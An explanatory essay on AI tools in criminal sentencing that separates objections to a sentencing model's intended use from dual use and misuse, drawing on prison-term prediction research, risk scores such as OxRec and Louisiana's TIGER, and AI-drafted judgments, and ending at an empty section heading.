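# Primary use versus dual use: should an AI system inform judges or automate sentencing?

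## Sentencing decisions, the AI tools offered to courts, and the question they raise

At sentencing, a court decides what punishment a convicted person will receive. Courts have used software to help with this for at least twenty years. In 2006 the Zichuan District People's Court in Shandong Province, China, introduced a sentencing program it had developed with a technology company, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in that country's criminal justice system. Judges in several countries now also see scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending, and a few have tried drafting their judgments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People disagree about whether such tools should inform the judge, set the sentence themselves, or stay out of decisions about liberty altogether.

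### What a sentencing judge decides

A judge usually chooses a sentence from a range. The legislature sets the maximum punishment for an offence, and sometimes a minimum. Aggravating factors raise the sentence within that range and mitigating factors lower it. Both kinds can concern either the offence or the offender, according to the Hobart Community Legal Service's *Purposes and Considerations of Sentencing*, a guide for readers in Tasmania. For example, careful planning is normally aggravating and remorse is normally mitigating. A guilty plea, which has nothing to do with how much harm the offender did, is the easiest factor to put in numbers. In South Australia's Magistrates Court, an early plea can reduce a sentence by up to 40%, for example from ten months to six, according to the Legal Services Commission of South Australia.

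To turn these facts into a sentence, a judge must know what the punishment is for, and the law lists several purposes. The *Sentencing Act 2020*, as enacted, requires courts in England and Wales to have regard to five when sentencing adults: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation to people affected by the offence. In the United States, *18 U.S.C. § 3553* requires federal judges to impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve a similar set of purposes, which also includes providing needed training and medical care, according to *Sentencing Factors* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington. In the Australian state of Victoria, the five purposes include denunciation, meaning public condemnation of the offence, and courts may sentence for one purpose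 or several, according to the Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Purposes*.

The English and American lists do not rank the purposes of sentencing, which can conflict. A long prison term may protect the public and deter others while taking away the job and family ties that make the offender more likely to reform. A persistent shoplifter will very probably steal again but does little harm each time, so protecting the public favors a longer term than would be just as punishment. The judge has to settle such conflicts case by case, and two careful judges may settle them differently.

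In February 2025, the Dutch court Rechtbank Rotterdam sentenced a defendant to 130 days in prison, minus time already spent in pre-trial custody (*ECLI:NL:RBROT:2025:2077*, 2025). The court held him less responsible for his conduct because his disorder and disability had influenced it, and intended clinical treatment to follow under a care order already in force. The sentence length alone does not show how far the judges lowered the term because of his condition, or that they intended him to receive treatment afterwards.

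That defendant was in custody before trial because of a separate decision about pretrial detention. A judge decides whether an accused person who has not yet been convicted will wait for trial at home or in jail. The usual grounds for jail are a fear that the accused will not come back to court or will commit an offence in the meantime. For parole, an official body, often a board rather than a judge, decides whether a prisoner who has served part of a term may spend the rest of it in the community under supervision.

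Both of these decisions depend largely on prediction, but sentencing depends on it only in part. A reliable forecast that an accused person will appear in court and commit no crime in the meantime largely settles whether to detain that person before trial. The same kind of forecast about someone convicted of a serious assault does not settle what punishment the assault deserves.

### What a model can put in front of a judge

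A model's output can reach a court as a predicted sentence, as a risk score, or as drafted text.

Prison-term prediction uses the text of a case to estimate the sentence a court would impose. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the task with a man named Cui, who got into a conflict with another man in a bar and then bit an officer's arm at the police station. The court gave Cui 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 months for obstructing public affairs. An accurate model, having learned from past cases, would take the description and the two charges and return those two terms. Freiberger (2024), in *AI be the judge*, gives a simplified example in which armed robbery has always brought ten years, so the algorithm suggests ten years for the next armed robber.

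Chinese courts have had simpler tools of this sort for some time. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that in a drunk-driving case, a judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage, and the software displays the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge may disregard it. The high court of Jiangsu Province has a platform that compares the actual sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning when the gap exceeds a fixed threshold.

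A risk score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, based on how similar people behaved, but does not specify a sentence. Dutch probation officers, for instance, used a tool called OxRec when preparing reports for courts. It estimated the risk of reoffending from characteristics such as age, gender, and alcohol or drug use, and the probation service ran it about 44,000 times a year, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *The Netherlands* (2026). The service suspended OxRec in February 2026, after research by the justice inspectorate indicated that it could overestimate or underestimate the risk and might discriminate. Nobody has established how many flawed scores probation officers relied on, or how many of those a judge then took into account.

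Scores of this kind need not involve anything a reader today would think of as AI. Freiberger points out that the score in OASys, the assessment system used for pre-sentence reports in England and Wales since the late 1990s, is calculated by following a fixed list of instructions that a person could carry out by hand. The best-known American tool is COMPAS, which courts have used to assess defendants' risk. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says such scores inform bail, sentencing and parole decisions. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) distinguishes pretrial models, which estimate the risk of flight or danger to the public and inform decisions on release and its conditions, from models of reoffending, which support sentencing, prisoner classification and supervision planning.

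A language model can draft part of a court's explanation of its decision. The district court in Rotterdam tried this in early 2025. After judges had decided a sentence, staff gave an AI tool selected and edited information from the case and had it draft the section explaining the sentence, which clerks and judges then revised. The court told the parties about it once the judgment was final. According to the Dutch legal news site Advocatie, the judges stressed that the AI had neither made nor prepared any decision, and they liked the efficiency and the clear structure. The Dutch judiciary's in-house chatbot, RechtspraakGPT, is for administrative work only, and its filters block requests such as "draft a decision", according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Courts in the Chinese province of Hainan have gone further, with a system that extracts the key facts of a case and helps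 draft the judgment itself, drawing on earlier rulings.

Defendants learn from a judgment's reasons why they received their sentence, and appeals often depend on those reasons. Using AI to draft them therefore matters, even though it seems the mildest of these uses because the draft gives the judge no figure to follow or reject. The order of work in Rotterdam is important because a judge who has already decided can check whether a draft gives the real reasons, while a judge who reads a persuasive draft first may be influenced by it.

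AI can also enter a sentencing hearing as material from one of the parties, which is a separate problem. On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals threw out a sentence of ten and a half years for manslaughter (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*). The victim's family had shown an AI-generated video in which the dead man appeared to speak words of forgiveness that his sister had imagined for him, and the trial judge had relied on it. The AI did not estimate risk or recommend a sentence, but the video raised a difficulty that risk scores and predicted sentences also raise. The appeal judges could see that it had influenced the trial judge, but they could not determine precisely how it had affected the sentence.

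### The 2019 paper and the questions of 2020

Chen and colleagues, of the Beijing company Gridsum and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, presented their model for predicting prison terms in November 2019 at a large conference on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The model was a neural network trained on published records of Chinese criminal cases. They thought such research could make criminal justice more efficient and fairer, but they also warned that a model could learn past discrimination, that judges could come to depend on it too much, and that a mistake could wrongly keep people in prison for years or free dangerous criminals. They therefore recommended a limited role for it in the "Review Phase", when other judges check the presiding judge's result. The model could serve there as "one anonymous checker", and they did not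 propose that it sentence anyone by itself.

The paper still caused a dispute, partly over whether the conference should have published it. The next year, three researchers at the University of Melbourne treated it as a test case for research ethics in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020), and said they had no wish to victimise the people who wrote it. Most of their article concerns the data and the rules for publication, but one paragraph discusses what the model is for. They wrote that their main concern was the model's primary use, the use its makers proposed, rather than dual use (the possibility that a system developed for one purpose serves another, usually harmful one) or misuse (use against the system's intended purpose or stated limits). On this view, a conscientious judge could cause the harm by using the model as its makers intended.

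They then asked, if the model only informed China's Supreme Court and did not automate its decisions, "what weight should judges give the system?" Chen and colleagues had recommended a slightly different use, but the question applies to any judge who sees the output. Weight here means how far the output moves a decision from what it would otherwise have been. Suppose a judge has 18 months in mind, sees a prediction of 12, and settles on 15. The prediction has moved the sentence halfway towards 12. Whether it should have moved the sentence that far, or at all, depends on what information the judge and the model each had that the other lacked.

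Leins and colleagues also asked whether algorithms belong in such decisions. They called it "arguable" that decisions about human freedom, and potentially about life and death, need more consideration than an algorithm gives, and hence that algorithms "should not be used at all". That would rule out advice to judges as well as automatic sentencing, but the reason they give only supports not letting an algorithm decide alone. A judge who looks briefly at its output may still give the case all the consideration it needs. The case against advice must also show that it impairs the judge's own thinking or that there is something wrong with the advice itself.

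Leins and colleagues also asked what biases the model had learned that could lead to unequal sentences. The dataset did not explicitly record defendants' demographics, but the text still contained surnames and references to places, which can reveal that someone belongs to an ethnic minority. Freiberger explains that even when developers remove ethnicity and gender from the data, a model can link harsher sentences to details that correlate with them, such as where a person lives. A 2017 review in England and Wales put the odds of a prison sentence for drug offences around 240% higher for offenders from minority ethnic backgrounds than for white offenders. Judges may not be responsible for all of that gap, but a model trained on such sentences could reproduce it whatever its cause. If judges' decisions are the problem, the criminal lawyer Elizabeth Tiarks asked Freiberger, "why would we train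 our algorithms on problematic decisions"?

Arguments about tools like these involve several questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the concern is the purpose the developers and the court intend or a different use that someone else makes of the tool. If the intended purpose is the problem, keeping the tool from people who would misuse it does not help. Another question is what the output means. A perfect prison-term model would predict what a court would probably do with a case, but it would not predict how the offender will behave or establish what the offender deserves. How much the output should count depends on that meaning and on how much the judge knows about the case that is missing from the model's input.

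Whether a model may decide sentences is a question of authority as well as accuracy. A model could be accurate enough to deserve a judge's close attention and still not be a legitimate choice to pass sentence. Warren and colleagues separate tools for "decision support only", where people keep full responsibility for the final decision, from fully automated systems that make and execute decisions with no human involvement. This distinction can be less clear in practice, because a model with no formal power could in effect decide many cases if the judges who consult it always follow its recommendations.

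## Dual use, misuse and primary use

Debates about the ethics of publishing AI research usually concern what other people might do with it. Leins and colleagues worried more about the use that the makers of the prison-term model recommended. This distinction is easy to miss because language technology researchers disagree about what dual use is. If a judge followed the model as its makers proposed and passed a discriminatory sentence as a result, that would be dual use under some published definitions but not others.

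### Competing definitions of dual use

Hovy and Spruit (2016) introduced the term "dual use" to natural language processing in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, and they used it broadly. They wrote that even research meant to do no harm can have "unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives". Most of their examples involve someone using a method for a new purpose. Techniques for identifying the author of a historic text can also unmask a political dissenter, and software that decodes slang can help a censor. In one example, however, a search or teaching tool that handles non-standard language badly can reinforce the idea that only the standard form is correct, even when everyone uses the tool as its designers intended.

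Leins and colleagues defined dual use as the situation where "a system developed for one purpose can be used for another". This definition requires a change of purpose but does not mention harm, although their main example is a harmful one, in which people could adapt GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, to write fake propaganda. A court that uses a sentencing model for sentencing has not changed the model's purpose, so dual use was the wrong heading for their main objection.

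Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, added intent to the definition of dual use. The EU's export-control definition, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, fitted too few language projects for their purposes. They surveyed people in the field and received 48 complete responses. Most respondents found their draft definition too vague. They settled on "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". This definition deliberately excludes unintended harm, such as the gender bias of translation programs, and any task whose primary use is itself harmful. Their example of such a task was predicting reoffending, for which they cited Leins and colleagues.

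That citation stretches its source. Leins and colleagues wrote about predicting sentences, not reoffending, and they called it only "arguable" that algorithms should stay out of such decisions. Kaffee and colleagues treated this disputed conclusion as settled, though they did see that an objection to a primary use needs its own heading. They also distinguish violence from sanction, which is roughly violence that people in power regard as justified, and their definition concerns violence. A prison sentence is clearly a sanction, so a court that relied on a biased model would probably fall outside the definition for that reason too.

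*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) returned to the broad definition for a survey of 23 researchers who work on text generation. Respondents listed over-reliance on machine-written text, which can lead to poor decisions, alongside scams and disinformation. A judge who trusted a machine-written draft judgment too much would therefore count as an example of dual use. However, when one respondent raised the mental health of the workers whose feedback helps train language models, van Miltenburg answered that treating these workers better is "clearly in our control" and that calling the matter dual use would reduce researchers' responsibility for it. The same argument applies to a model's recommended use, since its makers choose what to recommend.

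Another respondent thought the survey's opening question ridiculous, because a creative person can do damage with matches, hammers or kitchen sinks. This is a fair criticism of a definition so broad that every tool meets it. But it doesn't answer an objection to a tool's intended use, because a hammer's intended use, driving nails, is not objectionable.

Treating an objection to the intended use as a dual-use problem also concedes too much. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) uses the term for technology whose primary purpose is "good (or at least not bad)" but which has a potentially harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. On that common understanding, anyone who calls a problem dual use grants that the primary use is acceptable, which Leins and colleagues were not willing to do.

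### Misuse, repurposing and plain error

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, defines "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system and puts it on the market. The intended purpose is the one stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the developers' unstated intentions don't count. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose in a way one could reasonably expect of people. A busy judge who hadn't read the instructions could misuse a system in this way without malice.

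Whether a use counts as misuse in this sense depends on how precisely the makers describe the purpose. Chen and colleagues proposed the primary use in dispute, which is as an "anonymous checker" in the review phase, after the presiding judge has reached a result. A presiding judge who looked at the prediction before settling on a sentence would be misusing the software, even if the court, the software and the predicted number were all the same. Chen and colleagues did not explain what should happen when the checker disagrees with the judge, or what "anonymous" means. If it means that the reviewing judges would not know a machine had raised the doubt, they could not take into account what a machine is likely to have missed.

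A reviewing judge who simply adopts the model's figure is harder to classify. Doing so goes against Chen and colleagues' warning about over-dependence, but the judge is an authorised user at the recommended stage of the case. If a large share of conscientious judges did the same, calling it misuse would blame them for a predictable effect of the design.

Repurposing is the official adoption of a tool for a decision that nobody designed it for, without any intent to harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technology for emergencies, treats dual use in general as the movement of capabilities between domains. One of its examples is a system for identifying vulnerable people that later helps to pick out "suspicious" behaviour. Officials who repurpose a tool usually have a reason they would defend in public, so a definition based on malice would not cover them. According to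 the European Commission's *Article 25* page, an organisation becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that moves it into the EU AI Act's high-risk category. In effect, the new purpose becomes a primary use for which the organisation is responsible.

A system with a sound purpose can still make errors. Chen and colleagues examined 100 examples of their model's output and found that it handled rare circumstances badly. People easily understand that someone who injures another person through excessive self-defence should get a lighter sentence, but the model's training data contained few such cases. Its only input was the prosecutors' accusation, which could also omit relevant facts, such as a recent previous conviction. More data and fuller case files might fix both problems.

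The definitions differ most clearly on two situations. In one, a state adopts a rehabilitation score for parole decisions. In the other, a court uses a sentence predictor as its makers recommend and punishes someone too harshly because the predictor is biased.

| Definition | What it depends on | Rehabilitation score used for parole | Biased sentence from the recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use: Hovy and Spruit, van Miltenburg | Unintended harm | Covered | Covered |
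| Dual use: Leins and colleagues | A change of purpose | Covered | Not covered |
| Dual use: Kaffee and colleagues | Malicious reuse | Not covered unless malicious | Not covered |
| Foreseeable misuse: AI Act | Departure from the provider's stated purpose | Covered if foreseeable | Not covered |

### A test in two questions

We can sort the objections better by asking two questions than by using these labels. Did the makers build the system for this purpose? Would the objection remain if the system always worked as they intended?

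When a tool is used as intended, an objection that would disappear if the tool worked perfectly is about error, and any other objection is to the primary use itself. When the tool is used for something else, an objection that would remain even if it worked perfectly concerns misuse, repurposing or malicious reuse, depending on who departed from the intended purpose and why. An objection to the new use that would disappear if the tool worked well there is a complaint that nobody has shown that it does.

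If the prison-term predictor worked perfectly in the review role that Chen and colleagues proposed for it, some objections would disappear. One is their concern that a model would struggle with the amount stolen or the quantity of drugs, because case descriptions do not record such figures uniformly. The objection about bias would be only partly resolved. A model may treat minority defendants badly because it has seen too few of them, which is an error that a perfect predictor would not make. But if it does so because the courts did, a perfect predictor would reproduce the disparity exactly. The objection that a person's liberty needs more consideration than an algorithm can give would also remain.

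A perfect predictor would also be unsuited to the recommended use. Chen and colleagues trained and scored their model against the terms that courts had imposed, so a model with a perfect score would always match the presiding judge's sentence, and the reviewing judges would learn nothing from it. The model is useful as a check only if it gives the usual sentence for similar facts and therefore differs from an unusual one. The reviewing judges must then work out whether the unusual sentence is a mistake or a proper response to an unusual case, however accurate the model is.

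Louisiana's use of a risk score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) is a case of repurposing, or close to it. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed the score with a federal grant of $1.75 million. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the plan was to give the prisoners most likely to reoffend many services, such as addiction counselling, therapy and job training, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Since 2024, state law has barred prisoners with a moderate or high TIGER rating from parole.

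According to Nordyke, parole was not TIGER's purpose. But officials began to use the scores in parole decisions in 2018, and in 2021 the university itself, reporting on the money the state had saved, advertised that they guided decisions about "who should (or shouldn't) be released on parole" (LSU, 2021). If promotional statements help to determine a system's purpose, as they do under EU law, parole had become one of TIGER's purposes before the legislature acted. The 2024 rule still went beyond anything Nordyke or the university described, because it used the score to prevent a hearing rather than to inform the parole board.

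Complaints about accuracy matter more in TIGER's new role than in its old one, though a perfectly accurate score would answer them. When TIGER was used to decide who got counselling, overestimating someone's risk meant they received help they did not need, whereas now the same error keeps them in prison. An error rate that was tolerable in a rehabilitation programme may be intolerable in a parole rule, so evidence that the tool worked in its first role does not carry over to the second. Critics also object that the score takes no account of what prisoners have done to reform. This is partly a complaint about accuracy, since reform ought to make reoffending less likely. But part of the objection would remain even if every forecast were correct, because prisoners would still have no hearing at which to argue their case.

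It is hard to say what purpose the makers of a general-purpose chatbot intended. In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, Argentina, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery, according to the appeal ruling of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel. The appeal court annulled the conviction after finding that the judge had used ChatGPT to draft part of the judgment. A phrase copied along with the draft reportedly revealed this, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257*. Prosecutors contested the annulment, as a case file from the provincial judiciary, the Poder Judicial del Chubut, shows.

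Under the EU's AI Act, whether this was an intended use of ChatGPT would depend on who sets the system's intended purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user does, by deciding what to do with the system. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the provider's documents also matter. *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (Smith, 2026) quotes a passage from the guidelines under which a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses. EU law does not bind a court in Argentina, but the same problem would arise anywhere, because one line in the terms of service could turn the same act from intended use into misuse without changing anything for the defendant.

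A better test here is to ask whether the objection would remain if the AI performed perfectly. According to Errepar's *Justice overturned* (2025), the appeal court objected that the judge had used the AI without supervision and that nobody could trace how it had handled the evidence. Even if the chatbot's draft were flawless, the defendant could not tell whether the judge had weighed the evidence. Pasting a case file into a commercial service may also expose private details, however good the answer is. By contrast, if the court had objected only that the chatbot got a date wrong, the objection would be about error.

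### Which remedies fit which objections

The staged release of GPT-2 is a well-known example of a remedy for misuse. OpenAI described the model in February 2019 but released only a small version because it worried about uses such as propaganda. Researchers reacted badly, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months while it studied the social effects with other organisations. Leins and colleagues report that it found minimal evidence of misuse and published the largest version that November.

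Staged release can help when the danger lies in what unknown users will do, because the developer can watch a few of them before giving the rest access. Suppose the company behind the prison-term model had supplied it to one court, then to ten, then to all of them. The delay might have revealed errors, but every court would have been using the model as its makers recommended. Staging would not have answered someone who thinks that predictions should not influence sentences, and their objection would have applied to more courts at each stage.

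Other controls on access have the same limit. Leins and colleagues compared the prison-term dispute with the case of Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who found a way to make bird flu pass between ferrets. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing, and later granted it. A licence can keep dangerous knowledge from people who would abuse it, but it does little when the worry is about a court that is entitled to use the software.

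Kaffee and colleagues' checklist for researchers has a similar gap. It includes questions about whether they have stated the intended use of their work, and whether anyone could use it for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The item on oppression might prompt researchers to consider bias, but no item covers whether the intended use is a good idea. Chen and colleagues could have confidently answered yes to the question about stating the intended use. Some of the people surveyed took a more suitable precaution by choosing tasks they thought unlikely to lead to harm. About a third took no precautions.

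When people object to a system's primary use, its makers or the authorities need to decide whether to abandon, forbid or narrow that use. Chen and colleagues narrowed it by proposing a checker rather than a machine that sentences people. Leins and colleagues thought it would have helped to involve the legal authorities, who could have commented directly on how courts would end up using such a model. A repurposed system needs new tests for the new decision and approval from someone who is accountable for it. If the problem is simply error, better data and more testing may be enough.

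EU legislators wrote this difference into a 2026 amendment to the AI Act that bans certain systems for making sexual images, including images of real people without their consent. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) bans systems intended to make such images, whatever their safeguards. If the images are only a foreseeable result of how a system works, the ban applies only where reasonable safeguards are missing. Safeguards can therefore address concerns about other people misusing a product, but they don't justify a product whose intended use is harmful.

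### The dispute over publication

Leins and colleagues considered whether the 2019 paper should have been published and gave a qualified answer. They found "ethical naivety and insensitivity" in it, because it mentioned no ethics approval and showed little engagement with future users or concern for defendants' privacy. But the conference's rules gave reviewers no basis for rejecting a paper on ethical grounds until the organisers added one for 2020. Leins and colleagues also doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body, should act as an ethical gatekeeper.

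Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) replied in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* that publication was permissible. Tsarapatsanis works in law and Aletras in computer science, and they had earlier helped to build a model that predicts human rights rulings. They begin from academic freedom, the freedom of scholars inside or outside universities to choose their topics and standards without undue pressure. They argue that reviewers should weigh this freedom as a value in its own right. If academic freedom is a right, they say, bad consequences justify restricting it only when the risk is "clear, present and significant". Speculative harm is not enough even if the value of academic freedom lies in the knowledge it produces.

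Tsarapatsanis and Aletras also argue that researchers do not have to prove their work harmless. In cases of doubt, research should go ahead unless the objectors can show a serious reason against it. They say Leins and colleagues gave no reason to expect that anyone would soon use the model to decide real cases, and no evidence that the Chinese authorities intended such "a radical reform of the judicial system". They conclude that the chance of harmful use was very small and that academic freedom outweighed it, but admit that they are not experts on China and might be wrong about the probability.

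The premise about academic freedom is reasonable, and Leins and colleagues could accept it. But academic freedom protects research and publication, not a court's decision to adopt the results. One can believe that Chen and colleagues had the right to publish and that no court should do what they recommended.

Placing the burden of proof on objectors makes sense for dual use. Nobody can list everything that other people might do with a model, and researchers who had to rule all of it out would publish nothing. When the researchers have proposed the use themselves, objectors must still show that it would be harmful, but they need not show that anyone is likely to think of it.

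Tsarapatsanis and Aletras miss this because they discuss the objection under the heading "dual-use", as if it concerned a further application of the model rather than the recommended one. The mislabelling damages the argument because probability has a different role in each kind of objection. An objection about misuse depends partly on how likely someone is to attempt it. But how much weight judges should give the model if they have it does not depend on how likely they are to get it.

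The probability that a court will use a paper does matter to whether it should be published, since a paper that no court acts on cannot lead to a bad sentence. Here the facts are against Tsarapatsanis and Aletras. They wrote of "an algorithm designed by academics", but four of the five people who wrote the 2019 paper worked for a technology company, and the paper recommended deployment. Courts in China had also been using sentencing software for years. The Zichuan court's program was fifteen years old when Tsarapatsanis and Aletras wrote, and Jiangsu's platform for flagging unusual sentences does much the same job as the proposed checker. Introducing this software took no radical reform of the judicial system, because the judges stayed in place.

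These examples do not show that any court adopted the 2019 model. They even suggest a better argument for publishing it. If courts already use such software, one more paper adds little to the danger, and open research lets outsiders examine what these models can and cannot do. Unlike the argument from low probability, this one holds even if courts are interested in using the model.

Both sides also argued as if the data consisted of the Supreme People's Court's own cases. Leins and colleagues wrote of informing "the Supreme Court" and noted that its decisions allow no appeal. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras answered that supreme courts issue final judgments, so the dataset was most unlikely to harm a defendant whose case reopened. Chen and colleagues do describe the data as "published records from the Supreme People's Court of China", but their footnote points to the public website where that court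 publishes judgments from courts at all levels. The contents fit this source. The dataset has nearly 239,000 criminal cases, with 157 types of charge and prison terms from one month to twenty years. The paper's example is the quarrel in a bar that ended with a bitten police officer, and no supreme court tries cases like that in such numbers.

Defendants in ordinary courts can appeal, so a higher court may since have overturned some of the judgments in the data. This makes Leins and colleagues' worry that annulled convictions would stay in the dataset more serious than they supposed. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras can no longer rely on the judgments being final, although it remains unlikely that a judge in a reopened case would consult a training dataset. The primary use also looks different, because a model trained on everyday judgments is suited to everyday courts, where any bias in it could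 affect far more defendants than ever come before a supreme court.

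## What a model's output tells a judge

A judge who sees "18 months" on a screen can't use the number sensibly without knowing how the model produced it and what would make it correct. The 2019 model is a good place to start because its makers described each step and measured how often the model was wrong.

### How the 2019 model produces a number

Chen and colleagues used 190,000 of their 238,749 cases to train the model, 23,797 for the final test and the rest to tune it. They took the prosecutors' accusation as input and extracted the charges and the prison term for each charge from the result of each judgment. About 22% of the cases involved more than one charge, and earlier models had predicted only the total term. Chen and colleagues thought separate predictions for each charge would be more accurate and easier to interpret.

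An accusation mixes facts that belong to different charges. In the case of Cui, the man who bit a police officer, the quarrel in the bar matters to the charge of creating disturbances, and the bite matters to the charge of obstructing public affairs. The model therefore processes the whole accusation once for each charge. It turns every word into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list to reflect the surrounding words.

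The model then applies a filter called a gate. The gate uses the word in its context and the charge to calculate a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the list, then multiplies the number by that value. A value near 0 suppresses the information and a value near 1 lets it through. If training has gone well, the gates for creating disturbances let through information about the quarrel and suppress most of the information about the bite, and the gates for the other charge do the reverse. The model worked best with three rounds of gating. A final network picks out the strongest signals from phrases of one to five words and converts them into a number of months.

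During training, the model adjusts itself to reduce its errors, so the way its makers measure an error matters. Chen and colleagues compared logarithms:

δ = |log(y + 1) − log(ŷ + 1)|

Here y is the actual term in months and ŷ is the predicted one. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so δ measures roughly how far off a prediction is in proportion to the sentence. Predicting 15 months instead of 12 gives a δ of about 0.21. Predicting 150 months instead of 120 gives about 0.22, although the error is ten times as long. The training penalty is half the square of δ when δ is below 1 and grows more slowly above that, so that a few extreme cases do not dominate. This penalty gave better results than the others tested. But it treats the 30-month error as hardly worse than the 3-month error, even though the difference might matter a great deal to the person serving the sentence.

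A fixed rule then combines the charges by setting the predicted total halfway between the longest single term and the sum of all the terms, with a cap of 240 months. If the model predicts both of Cui's terms correctly, the longest is 12 months and the sum is 24, so the total is (12 + 24)/2 = 18 months. Chen and colleagues chose this rule for simplicity, in place of the Chinese regulations on combining punishments. The model did not learn it from cases, so a judge who had 21 months in mind for Cui and saw 18 could not infer from the difference how courts usually combine two such terms.

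On the test cases, the prediction for a single charge exactly matched the actual term 8.92% of the time and fell within 20% of it 42.61% of the time. For the total term, 40.43% of predictions were within 20%, compared with 35.75% for the best competing model. If the actual sentence is 36 months, any prediction from 28.8 to 43.2 months counts as within 20%.

These figures weaken the case for the checking role that Chen and colleagues recommended. If the software had flagged every case in which its total differed from the real one by more than 20%, it would have flagged about 60% of the test cases. Reviewing judges would probably soon learn to ignore the flags.

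### How accurate predictions are now

Most of the newer systems use language models, and many look things up before they answer. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can search statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines.

A fraud case from Hunan Province shows why this should help. A man named Deng cheated someone out of 50,000 yuan. National law allows up to three years in prison if the amount is "large" and three to ten years if it is "huge". The Hunan high court's rules set the boundary between the two, and they put 50,000 yuan in the "huge" category. Because Deng had confessed, paid compensation and obtained the victim's forgiveness, the judge imposed the minimum of three years. An older system missed the Hunan rule and predicted one to two years.

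The example comes from *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, by a different team, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026). They trained a language model to search such sources and tested it on single-charge cases, counting a prediction as correct if it fell in the right one of ten ranges, such as six to nine months. The model was correct in 46.18% of cases from a standard Chinese dataset, compared with 42.05% for a simple classifier based on word frequencies, a technique from the 1990s. The gap was wider on a second dataset, at 44.29% to 33.16%, so the older method seems to depend more on test cases that resemble its training data.

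*VERDICT* (2026) reports a similar figure for a team of AI agents, which gave the right range in 45.68% of cases. This is stronger evidence because the judgments all date from after January 1, 2025, too late for the underlying language models to have been trained on them. The system named the correct charge 85.84% of the time.

Ranges are a crude measure, since a prediction that is one month out can land in the wrong range, but measures of the size of the error show similar results. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to reason from facts to statutes, charges and sentences, and tested them on recent Chinese cases. Their best sentencing score implies an average error of at least about 20% of the actual term. In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write the reasoning and outcome of 1,022 criminal judgments. Google's Gemini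 3 Pro did best on the length of the punishment, scoring 0.786 on a scale where 1 is an exact match. For a 36-month sentence, a prediction of about 28 or 46 months would get that score. The same model scored 0.974 on naming the charge.

Giving a model more legal text doesn't always make its sentence predictions more accurate. In *LegalChainReasoner* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small language model's predictions were wrong by 17.29 months on average. Adding the text of the relevant statutes raised the error to 18.88 months. The error fell to 15.41 months only when the researchers broke the statutes down into conditions and consequences. *GLARE* (2025) covers charges and statutes but leaves out sentences because of their "subjective nature". According to *LegalGraphRAG* (2026), predicting the exact term "remains difficult for all models".

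Progress on ordinary Chinese cases has been modest over seven years. In 2019, fewer than half of the predictions were within 20% of the true term, so the median error was somewhat more than 20%. The average error of the good recent systems is still about that size, although none of these scores converts exactly into those of 2019.

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result. It tested models on 128 criminal cases drawn from a collection covering 18 countries, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave the exact sentence in 85.16% of them. A much smaller model with downloadable weights managed 28.91%, so the model's strength clearly matters. The researchers made the task easier by supplying the candidate statutes and comparable precedents for each case, which a system in court would have to find for itself. All the cases also had publicly released recordings or footage, so a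 model may have recognised some of them even though the researchers had changed the participants' names. Whether a model like GPT-5.6 would do as well on thousands of unpublicised burglaries is an open question, but it would be rash to assume that predictions will stay as poor as the Chinese figures suggest.

Most published scores in this field also come from data unsuited to predicting future decisions. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers and found only 12 that used suitable data. The others mostly relied on the facts as courts state them in their judgments. A court writes that account after hearing both sides and selects the facts that matter to its decision. In one experiment with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the best model scored 0.92 out of 1 when it used the final judgments and only 0.64 when it used facts available beforehand.

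This criticism applies to Hu and colleagues' test, which supplied the courts' own findings of fact. It applies less to Chen and colleagues' 2019 model, because an accusation exists before the trial and they meant the model for the review stage. A judge who wanted a prediction before deciding would have less information to give the model, and should expect it to do worse than its published score.

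### What a correct prediction would mean

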